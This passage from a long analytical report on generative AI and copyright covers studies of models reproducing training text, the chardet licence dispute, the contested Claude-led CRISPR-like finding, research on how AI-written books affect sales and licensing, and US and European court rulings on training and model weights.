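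These totals hold only if the rate has stayed the same. The sampled chats date from 2022 to 2024, when ChatGPT ran on models that OpenAI has since replaced several times. Newer models might copy less because the safeguards have improved, or more because larger models tend to memorise more.

The same arithmetic helps OpenAI on any single article. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so 438,000 copies a year, spread evenly, would mean one copy a year for every 25 works, and each copy would typically be a sentence or two. Nobody could use ChatGPT's accidental quotations as a substitute for a newspaper subscription. The quotations might still breach copyright, and someone whose article was quoted often would have a stronger complaint than the average suggests.

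The logs also provide some evidence about whether users could tell where copied text came from. The experts' first reports identified 68 alleged copies of news articles or books in the 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them. That leaves five in which a user might have received someone's words without knowing it, or about one in 22 million conversations.

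But the source of the text may be obvious only to the user. Someone who pastes half an article into ChatGPT and asks it to continue knows where the text came from, though readers of her website won't know if she publishes the result there.

The publishers think that copied passages would have come with bylines if OpenAI had left the bylines in its training data. OpenAI's software extracts the main text of a web page and may drop the author's name, which the company calls a side effect. OpenAI points out that the publishers' experts ran no experiment to support their theory. A researcher could test it by training two small models on the same articles, one with bylines and one without, and checking whether the first model's quotations name the right author. If they did, a choice about data cleaning would explain some of the missing credit.

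For now, the publishers are pressing their claims about outputs only against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. PPC Land reports that they consider the claims against OpenAI premature until the court rules on the sanctions they requested in July.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Programmers who use a code assistant want working code and usually don't care where it comes from. In *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (2021), Albert Ziegler of GitHub measured how often they receive copied code. He examined 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot had made to about 300 employees during an internal trial.

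An automatic search found substantial overlap with the training code in 473 suggestions, or about one in 960. Ziegler then reviewed these by hand and set aside near-repeats of the same suggestion, repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, and code that most programmers would write in much the same way. This left 41 suggestions that he considered real recitation, about one in 11,000, or one every ten weeks for a typical user.

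The rate fell more than tenfold because Ziegler narrowed his definition of copying. The narrower count is better for judging whether Copilot takes anything original from programmers, because the wider one included material that nobody owns, such as the Greek alphabet. But it relies on the judgment of an employee of the company that sells Copilot. Copilot mostly recited code that appears in many different files, and it tended to do so when it had little of the user's code to work from. In one empty file, it suggested the text of the GPL, a licence that critics accuse it of removing from code.

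In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave 14 language models the opening line and description of real open-source functions and asked them to write the rest. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the results were so similar to existing code that independent creation was unlikely. Most of the models failed to give the correct licence for that code, especially when it was a licence like the GPL. These rates are much higher than Ziegler's, partly because each prompt described a function that already existed.

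The most relevant study of ordinary prose is *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, by Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024). They asked popular chatbots for everyday writing such as letters and tutorials, then searched the answers for passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in a large collection of web text. Up to 15% of the chatbots' text matched, and a few answers matched entirely. Human writing on the same subjects overlapped with the web text far less.

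The finding that 15% of a chatbot's prose matches the web and the finding that only one chat in 800,000 contains a copied news article come from studies that measure different things. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, so "please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any questions" would count as a match in the first study. Aerni and colleagues also compared the answers with a large part of the web, while the experts in New York looked for particular publishers' articles. Most of the 15% probably belongs to nobody in particular. The comparison with human writers still suggests that chatbots rely on existing phrases more than people do.

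All three studies used models that are now at least two years old. Their definitions of a match are still useful for judging newer claims, because requiring longer matches reduces the amount of copying found, and companies and critics can each choose the length that suits their case.

### The chardet rewrite

Text matching would miss cases in which a system passes on the value of someone's work in different words. Two disputes from 2026 concern this possibility, but they aren't evidence of how common it is, since people heard about them because somebody objected.

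Chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a file uses, so that accented letters and Chinese characters display correctly. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under the LGPL, a relative of the GPL with a similar rule for modified versions. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had maintained the library for more than a decade, released version 7.0, which he had rewritten with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. He put the new version under the MIT licence, which lets companies use the code in proprietary products and keep their changes private.

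Pilgrim objected on the project's GitHub page that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. Programmers who want to replace a program without infringing its copyright often use a "clean room", in which the people who write the new code have never seen the old code. Pilgrim pointed out that Blanchard knew the old code very well. He also argued that using a code generator gave Blanchard no additional rights.

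Blanchard conceded that there had been no clean room, but argued that the purpose of one is to ensure that new code does not derive from the old, and that he could show this by measurement. He ran both versions through JPlag, a program universities use to detect plagiarism in students' code. The highest similarity it found between a new file and an old one was about 1.3%, compared with 80% or more between earlier releases. He also said that he started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base its work on code under the LGPL or GPL.

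The measurement is good evidence that version 7.0 copies little of the old text. JPlag compares program structure, so renaming variables would not hide copying. But the new library has the same name as the old one, does the same job and accepts the same commands, so existing users can switch without changing their own programs. Much of the value of Pilgrim's work has therefore passed to a version without his licence terms. Copyright mostly leaves such functional features free for others to use, so the rewrite may be lawful, but that does not answer Pilgrim's complaint.

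Simon Willison, who built the search engine for Stable Diffusion's images, also wrote on his blog that Claude had very probably trained on chardet, which is popular and public. An instruction not to use the old code can't remove what the model learned from it. To find out whether this mattered, someone would have to give the same task to a model trained without chardet and see whether it did as well. Even then, Blanchard's own knowledge would complicate the result, since he directed and reviewed the work.

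If a programmer had rewritten chardet by hand and changed the licence, Pilgrim would have had the same objection. Coding assistants make such a rewrite much less work. For a small library, the labour of rewriting may have protected the licence as much as copyright did. The case shows that one maintainer could remove that protection with an AI system's help, but not that Claude stored or reproduced Pilgrim's code.

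### The CRISPR-like system

The other dispute is about credit for a scientific discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a system of enzymes that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes. The company said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases over 21 hours. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

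Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by a team there (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of copying on purpose. He thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company's account implied.

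Anthropic told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biologists had no access to them. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen work could not have reached Anthropic's project by either route. Anthropic's people might still have known where to look from published research or from talking to other scientists.

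The similarity between the findings is weak evidence of copying. Two people would almost certainly not write the same page of a novel independently, because there are countless ways to write a page. But an enzyme system exists in nature, so anyone who searches the right DNA sequences may find it. Scientists have often made the same discovery at about the same time. Similar mistakes or the same arbitrary choices of method would be stronger evidence, because they don't follow from the enzyme system itself.

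Copyright does not cover discoveries, so it would be little help to the Copenhagen team even if the team's idea had passed through Claude. The harm would be the loss of priority, the credit scientists give to whoever finds something first, and a search for verbatim text would not detect it. The opt-outs and dataset records that matter to novelists would not help either, since the researchers gave their work to the system themselves.

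Anthropic has most of the records that could settle the matter. The instructions it gave the 950 agents would show how far people had guided them towards this kind of enzyme. An independent reviewer who could examine Anthropic's access logs and training records might be able to confirm or contradict its two denials. The Copenhagen team can show when it made its finding and what it told Claude, but it can't see what happened to that information afterwards.

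## Studies of the market for human work, and surveys of creators

If ChatGPT almost never quotes a novel or a newspaper article, copied text is unlikely to be the main way writers lose money to AI. They could still lose readers to machine-written books, or lose fees that developers would otherwise have paid them.

### Three kinds of harm

Andrea Bartz could lose money on *The Lost Night* in three ways. A reader might get enough of the novel from a chatbot to skip buying it. A developer might train on the book without paying a licence fee it would otherwise have paid. Or she might lose readers to thousands of other thrillers that people publish using AI, a harm called market dilution. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other creators' groups allege all three kinds of harm in a brief against the legal research company Ross Intelligence.

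Novelists face the least risk of direct replacement. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls it implausible that someone who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page *The Corrections* would choose a short summary instead. A summary could replace a guidebook or a news story more easily, but mostly by passing on facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

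OpenAI argues that dilution is ordinary competition, which copyright does not forbid. The US Justice Department takes the same view, according to Sag. Sag adds in his own brief that individual rights are poorly suited to a harm that falls on authors collectively.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, reply that the developer copied and the human competitor did not. This is a reason to treat the developer differently, but it doesn't show that the copying caused the flood of new books. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text could write equally popular romances, human romance novelists would lose the same sales without any infringement. The judge in the case book authors brought against Meta wanted to know how the threat would differ if developers could not copy the books.

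Counting lost licence fees as harm risks circular reasoning. A developer owes a fee only if its use is unfair, so a court that counts the missing fee as harm has already assumed that the use is unfair, which is the question it is deciding. Every fair use, even a quotation in a review, costs the owner a fee in this sense. The RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), from the American record companies' trade group, argues that the reasoning is not circular here because a workable market for licensing music to AI developers already exists.

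Sag objects that a licence granting access or avoiding a lawsuit does not establish a broader market. A developer that pays a newspaper may well get clean files and paywalled articles as well as permission to train. Such deals show that developers will pay for these things together. A contract that priced permission to train separately would be better evidence for the record companies.

### A test of readers' preferences

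Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested whether AI can compete with trained writers at imitating well-known authors. They recruited 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing and asked them for passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The writers received sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

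For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works, which they bought as ebooks, leaving out the original passage that the writers and models were imitating. Readers then chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The percentages in the first two rows are converted from the paper's odds ratios.

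| Model and question | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Instructions only: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author: closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on the author: better written | 58% | 70% |

One of the paper's headline figures, an odds ratio of 8.16 for the MFA writers' judgments of style after fine-tuning, corresponds to choosing the AI passage about 74% of the time. The ratio sounds more dramatic because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. It does not mean that the writers chose the AI passage eight times as often.

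Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost a median of $81 per author. The MFA writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the AI text would still have needed a lot of editing to become a novel.

The human passages were also imitations, and readers never chose between an AI passage and one by Han Kang herself, so the experiment is better evidence about the threat to writers for hire than to Han Kang. The 450-word passages were also too short to test whether a model can sustain a plot. On the other hand, companies have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

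The experiment also lacks a control that matters for copyright, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on out-of-copyright novels. Fine-tuning removed many of the clichés that put the MFA writers off and cut the share of passages that a leading AI detector caught from 97% to 3%, but training on any good fiction might have done the same. If the control model had written equally well, the improvement in quality would not have depended on protected books. Imitating a living author's style probably does depend on her books, but copyright does not protect style.

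Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon conclude that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate her should not be fair use. They consider the fair-use case stronger for a general-purpose model, because many of its uses don't compete with any particular author.

### What happened to sales

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of dilution so far. It covers a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran an AI detector on the full text of each book and matched the books to daily sales figures from a major publisher. They counted a book as substantially AI-written if the detector flagged more than 25% of it. Such books made up 20% of the sample but earned 11.3% of the revenue in the period around their release. Their share of sales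 in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

The number of books in the sample with sales in a given quarter was 19 times as high in early 2026 as in early 2023, but their combined revenue was only nine times as high, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. Some of that fall would probably have happened without AI, because older books usually sell less. The sample has no books from before 2023, so every title in it was new at the start, and many were two or three years old by the end.

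A fairer comparison counts only each book's revenue in its first 90 days. By this measure, average revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genre groups. For books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven of the eight, so the decline isn't just due to poor sellers being added to the average. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared last and least, and where revenue per book with no detected AI text rose by 35%. The researchers think this makes a general slump an unlikely explanation. One exception among eight is fairly weak evidence, since a change in readers' tastes could produce the same pattern.

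The detector missed nearly all the fine-tuned passages in the earlier experiment, so some of the novels classified as human may be machine-written. The researchers rightly describe their comparisons as associational. The results are what dilution would produce, but they don't prove that AI books caused the fall.

The top-earning producer of AI-written books took in $1.7 million across eight titles, before Amazon's commission, and the best-selling title earned $643,000. AI developers earned only what these producers paid for their tools. Dilution on Amazon therefore moves income mostly from some writers to others, and much less to AI companies.

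Another study of Amazon reaches a less alarming conclusion. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, built a sample of more than 333,000 ebooks to represent the 10 million released on the site between 2020 and 2025. Monthly releases roughly tripled, from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon disputed this growth but would not share its own figures, according to FlowingData (2026). A revised version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, reports that more than half of the books released in 2025 contain AI text. It also reports that readers use those books less, and that authors who were already active have kept up their output of books without AI.

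Both studies can be right, because a novelist can publish as many books as before and earn less from each. Reimers and Waldfogel measured usage, mainly by counting readers' ratings, rather than revenue. They have lowered their estimate of how much readers gain from the new books. In the January version of the paper, they predicted that AI could eventually raise the benefit consumers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. In a later abstract they put the gain at 7% for 2025, and in the current one they describe it as modest without giving a figure.

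In December 2022 a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would accept AI images, but it required sellers to label them and kept them out of certain markets. This gave Goldberg and Lam a natural experiment, because they could compare markets that were open to AI images with those that were closed. According to the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), they found that opening a market raised total sales by 82% but cut sales of non-AI images by 28%. The number of artists making non-AI images fell by 29%, though some of them may have started using AI.

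This is stronger evidence of displacement than the book studies because the marketplace's rule created a comparison group. The effect would look too large if buyers moved from closed markets to open ones, and too small if customers generated their own images instead of buying stock, since that would reduce sales in both kinds of market. Goldberg told Stanford GSB that AI outputs are substitutes for the human-made images used in training, and the sales figures support him on substitution. But the rule changed whether AI images were on sale, not what the image generators had trained on, so the experiment can't show how much of the displacement depended on training on copyrighted images.

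OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, compared sales trends for more than 100 of the titles in the authors' lawsuit with those for books that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI offers this as proof that training did no harm. Although it comes from a party to the case, it is reasonable evidence that training on a book does not make a model replace that particular book. It can't rule out market dilution, because large numbers of AI novels would hurt sales of both groups alike.

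Leonard also found no systematic fall in the authors' sales after OpenAI launched its products. This counts against dilution, at least for well-known authors. But he left out books with low sales, whose authors may be more exposed because their readers are less likely to look for them by name.

### What protected works add to a model

Value could also pass to developers more simply, if protected works improve a model that the developer then sells. Norway's culture ministry looked into this early, asking the National Library for evidence to help design a scheme for compensating authors. Rights holders agreed to let researchers use their works for the study.

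In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues compare two models of 7 billion weights, each trained from scratch for the same number of steps. The first was trained on public web pages, open documents and out-of-copyright works. The second was also trained on books and newspapers that publishers control, and scored 6.73% better on average across 28 tasks in Norwegian, such as translation, summarising and answering questions.

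The researchers then trained the first model further on one kind of protected work at a time. Newspapers improved its score by 6.37%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, however, and the researchers say the field still needs tests of creative writing and plot understanding, where novels would be most likely to help.

The gain from protected works may also come partly from having more text. The first collection had 40 billion words and the second 82 billion, so the first model was trained on its material about three times over and the second only twice. Adding the same quantity of unprotected text instead would show how much of the gain came from the protected works being edited and professionally written. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing and mainly English model, instead of from scratch, the protected works made very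 little difference. They suggest that Mistral had already been trained on enough text, or that its undisclosed training data included similar works.

Books3 allows a rougher test on commercial models. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) asked models to fill in a missing character's name in short passages from 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3. Books3 contains far more books from some years than from others, so they used publication year to estimate the effect of inclusion. Inclusion raised accuracy by 21–23% for OpenAI's models and by 7–9% for Claude, Gemini and the larger of two Llama models. The effect was greater for less popular books, presumably because the models had fewer reviews and summaries to learn from.

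The method assumes that publication year affects the models' answers only through Books3, which is doubtful if other pirate libraries are also richest in books from those years. Sag objects more fundamentally, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, that recalling a missing name measures memorisation and has little to do with how well a model translates or summarises. He is right that the 21–23% is not a general improvement in the product, and Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow. *Stacked from One* (2026) uses a broader measure and reports that models given further training without Books3 were worse at predicting text. It suggests that well-structured professional writing may explain the difference.

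None of these results measures the value of a single book. A publisher with thousands of titles could use the Norwegian figures to argue that its books improve a model, but one novelist's contribution would be too small to detect.

### Who gets paid

AI companies have bought licences mainly from large organisations. The Copyright Alliance cites OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, Amazon's with The New York Times in May 2025, and Getty Images' with the search company Perplexity in October 2025. Universal Music and Warner Music each announced partnerships with Stability AI in late 2025. Princeton University Press joined the market in August 2026 through the company Cashmere.

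These companies seldom disclose prices. Jia and Nagaraj cite a reported $60 million a year for access to Reddit's posts, and note that there is no established way to value such data. The Reddit price is little help to a novelist trying to value a book, because it covers an enormous collection of posts that users wrote and Reddit controls. Prices may also change as new evidence appears. After the Norwegian researchers shared their results, some rights holders demanded that existing agreements be reinterpreted, and the researchers had to withhold the models they had planned to release.

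Individual creators and small publishers are mostly left out of licensing deals because negotiating with each of them would cost more than their work is worth to a developer. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, cite a study of 2 billion images listed by LAION in which 23% came from ten web domains. A developer that signed with all ten would still have no licence for the other 77%.

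A collective licence like STIM's would spare developers those negotiations, but Cooper, Martens and colleagues doubt that this is feasible, since the collecting organisation would bear the cost of finding and paying everyone. They suggest a mixed system that pays royalties where authorship can be reliably attributed and puts the rest of the money into a fund, such as one for small publishers. The fund would support writers in general, without anyone having to decide whose novel a model had used.

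Compulsory payment would also affect competition among developers. In a brief in the OpenAI litigation, the United States (2026) warns that only the largest technology companies might have the capital to pay licence fees. MSI's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?* argues that making AI images more expensive to produce would leave more of the market to human artists. Whether it would depends on how the fee is charged. A single payment for training would do little to slow the flood of AI-generated books on Amazon, because it adds nothing to the cost of generating another novel. A charge on each output would do more because it raises that cost.

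### What authors report

Surveys can reach authors whose sales researchers cannot observe, but the results depend heavily on who responds and what they are asked. Reimers and Waldfogel cite a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors by BookBub, a book promotion service. In it, 45% said they used AI to help with their work, 48% said they did not and had no plans to, and 7% said they might in future. More than three-quarters of those who did not use it thought it unethical.

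About two-thirds of the respondents had only self-published, and 96% had begun publishing by 2023. Publishers can therefore learn little from the results about literary novelists, and the sample includes few of the newcomers who have entered the market with AI. Another survey cited in the same paper found that 61% of writers used AI tools. The gap between 45% and 61% may come from the wording, since a writer who checks her grammar with an AI tool might say she uses one but not that it assists with her work.

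Both figures measure use rather than lost income. A survey of losses would have to ask authors what they earned before and after a given date, and ask separately what they expect to earn in future. It would also have to find people who had stopped writing, who are easy to miss and may have lost the most.

Even an accurate report of lost income leaves the cause uncertain. Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, describes Jess Michaels, a self-published author who reports that her sales have fallen sharply as ChatGPT has improved. Her sales figures would establish the loss, but attributing it to AI would require comparing her sales with those of similar authors in genres with few AI-generated books. A further comparison would be needed to attribute the loss to training on protected books.

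### Separating training from competition

That last comparison needs a model trained without the protected works. Researchers could train two models as the Norwegian team did, one with protected fiction and one with the same amount of other text, then have both write novels and see which ones readers buy. If both models' novels sold equally well, AI would still be competing with novelists, but its ability to compete would not come from the copying.

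*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure, the data compliance gap, of how obeying website owners' opt-outs affects a model. To be useful here, it would have to cover sales as well as benchmark scores, since a model could lose a little accuracy and still write novels that sell.

The result would also depend on what the second model leaves out. As with the image generators, removing one author's work would probably change very little, but removing every unlicensed book might change the model's novels a great deal. If developers would have bought licences rather than do without the books, the models would have been just as good and AI novels would still have crowded the market, so authors have lost only the licence fee.

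## What courts have found

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion over how it had obtained their books. The judge had already ruled that training Claude on the books was lawful. Other courts have since found liability for training itself, for works stored in a model's weights, and for outputs, though some have rejected liability on several of these grounds.

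### Anthropic's two libraries

Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025. He divided the company's conduct into separate uses of the books and asked whether each was fair.

Alsup ruled that copying the books to train Claude was fair use. He called training "exceedingly transformative" and compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer. The authors warned that Claude would produce a flood of competing books. He answered that they could make the same complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and that copyright does not protect authors from such competition. He added that the case would have been different if Claude had given users infringing copies.

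He also excused the scanning of printed books, for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each book, destroyed the paper copy and kept the scan to itself, so it still had only one copy of each.

Alsup reached a different conclusion about the pirated books. Anthropic had kept them as a permanent library, including titles it had decided not to train on, and he held that this library replaced copies the company should have bought. Buying a title later did not cancel the infringement, though it might reduce the damages. He doubted that any developer could justify downloading a pirated book it could have bought, even if it deleted the file immediately after training.

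*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) summarises the ruling as protecting training on lawfully obtained books. Alsup's holding was broader, because it covered training copies of the plaintiffs' books, which Anthropic had pirated. An author could therefore have a claim over the pirated file in Anthropic's library but not over the copy that engineers made from it to train Claude.

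A month later Alsup let the three authors sue on behalf of other owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from the two shadow libraries, which greatly increased the damages it could owe. In the United States, an owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages without proving lost sales. These start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list had 482,460 works, so Anthropic faced between about $362 million and $72 billion in damages. The settlement comes to about $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees.

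The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not any of its models. The authors gave up only claims about past conduct. They granted no licence for future training, and they kept the right to sue over Claude's outputs.

The list included only books that had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and had been registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. An author abroad who had never registered in the United States received nothing, even if their book had also been downloaded. These requirements partly explain why seven million files yielded fewer than half a million paid titles, though many of the files were also duplicates. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default.

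The settlement creates no precedent, and it ended the case before an appeals court could review what Alsup had said about training.

### Meta wins on a thin record

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had explored licensing books, then dropped the idea and downloaded them from shadow libraries.

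Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta. He agreed that training was highly transformative, so the outcome depended on harm to the market. The authors suing Meta said Llama could reproduce their books, but their own expert could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They also claimed lost licence fees, but Chhabria rejected that argument as circular.

Chhabria thought the plaintiffs could have won the case on market dilution, but they had barely raised the point and had offered no evidence for it. He thought dilution would probably do little to famous authors but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. He wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances, and that his decision showed only that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments".

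The ruling binds only the thirteen plaintiffs, because this was not a class action. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised almost all of J.K. Rowling's first novel, but she was not a plaintiff. Most of the plaintiffs had far weaker evidence that the model had retained their work.

The two judges also disagreed about pirated copies. Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use from training. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, and so found them fair as well. The facts differed somewhat, since Anthropic had wanted a general library. Even so, a developer that pirates a book and immediately trains on it would probably win under Chhabria's approach and lose under Alsup's. Chhabria left open a separate claim that Meta had also distributed books through torrenting, which normally uploads pieces of a file to other people while downloading the rest.

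In a further order that week, Chhabria rejected the authors' claim that Meta had violated section 1202 by removing copyright notices from their books. Section 1202 forbids such removal if it conceals infringement, and he held that there was no infringement to conceal because the copying was fair use. Guadamuz had made the same argument against the Copilot complaints in 2021. The programmers who sued GitHub had already lost their own section 1202 claim in 2024, for a different reason. The judge required them to show that Copilot had output identical copies of their code, and they appealed.

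### Westlaw's headnotes

The first ruling on AI training from a US appeals court concerned a search engine. Ross Intelligence built it to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from judges' opinions, which are in the public domain. To train the software to match passages to questions, Ross hired a company called LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos as examples. Each memo contained a question and four to six passages, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

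The memo writers took many of their questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. The writers could easily turn a headnote into a question, and the linked passage was usually the "great" answer. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos. For 2,243 of them, he found the question so close to the headnote, and so unlike the opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

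On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling against Ross. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes had the "creative spark" that copyright requires. Ross's use was not fair, because the company "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, charged similar prices, and won over some of Westlaw's law firm customers.

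The holding is narrow. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's software wrote nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this point, but lawyers expect to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large suits against AI companies are in California and New York.

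Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed the main differences from those suits: Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed more directly. Not all of these differences favour AI companies. A novel is far more creative than a headnote, so a novelist has a better argument than Thomson Reuters on the second fair use factor.

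In one respect the result is worse for developers than its narrowness suggests. Ross's users saw only passages from public opinions, never the headnotes. The trial judge had counted this in Ross's favour in the 2025 ruling that Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes, and Sag's test would also do so unless the copying did significant harm to the market. Ross still lost. Its software had learned from the editors' judgment about which passage answers which question, and it gave users the benefit of that judgment without showing them anything the editors had written, which is very close to what critics mean by laundering.

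Ross also used an intermediary to do the copying, but this did not protect it. According to Stevens & Lee's *Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*, Thomson Reuters told the court that Ross had gone to LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase and a subcontractor had copied, so the judges did not have to decide the point.

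Thomson Reuters said it was pleased with the appeals court's ruling, and Ross's representatives did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, draws the broad conclusion stated in its title.

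Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did fair use a disservice. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways, because protecting the words would give the owner control of the idea. Many headnotes are open to this objection because Westlaw told its editors to generally follow the court's language. At the hearing, Ross's lawyer said these instructions were meant to remove creativity. According to LawNext's *At 3rd Circuit, Judges Press ROSS and Thomson Reuters on Fair Use* (2026), Judge Bove suggested that an editor who condenses an opinion still has to decide what is worth keeping.

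The objection is weaker for the headnotes that Ross lost on. The trial judge had selected those whose wording appeared in the memos and could not have come from the underlying judicial opinion. If a headnote and the opinion it summarized stated the same legal point in noticeably different words, there was more than one way to state it.

Ross's lawyer also argued that the company took only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400, ten times the number in the ruling, so he was presumably counting every headnote in dispute. The percentage is a poor measure of harm, because Ross copied the headnotes it needed.

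### The pending case against OpenAI

The New York litigation against OpenAI will probably produce the next major US ruling on generative models. OpenAI has asked Judge Sidney Stein to hold that its training was fair use, and the copyright owners have asked for partial judgment against OpenAI. Both requests are pending. People who are not parties to the case have filed 56 amicus briefs.

Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, not the Third. The Second Circuit ruled for the copiers in HathiTrust and Google Books, but it ruled against Texaco for photocopying articles, partly because publishers already had a workable way to license copies. That reasoning helps copyright owners who can point to existing licensing deals with AI companies.

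Stein has much more evidence than Chhabria had, including sales comparisons, licensing contracts and the search of 20 million chats. He is therefore less likely to decide the case because evidence is missing.

The US government has intervened on market dilution, the question that Chhabria thought could decide such cases. The Justice Department regards it as ordinary competition, while the Copyright Office, which belongs to the legislative branch, had accepted it as a form of market harm in its 2025 report. Stein may give weight to either view, but neither binds him. Ross had also drawn the Third Circuit's attention to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges still ruled against Ross.

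In October 2025, Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe copyright by summarizing their books. He thought a reasonable jury could find a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel. The ruling only allowed the claim to continue. A summary can infringe without quoting a sentence, so OpenAI's very low count of verbatim copies does not rule out infringement.

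More cases will go to other judges, whatever Stein decides. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counts eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

### Weights in London and Munich

European courts have addressed more directly whether a model is itself a copy. Within eight days in November 2025, a judge in London said that Stable Diffusion was not a copy, and a court in Munich said that two of OpenAI's models were.

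In the London case, Getty Images dropped much of its broad suit against Stability AI before judgment. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had infringed by bringing the finished weights into the country, since UK law forbids importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy".

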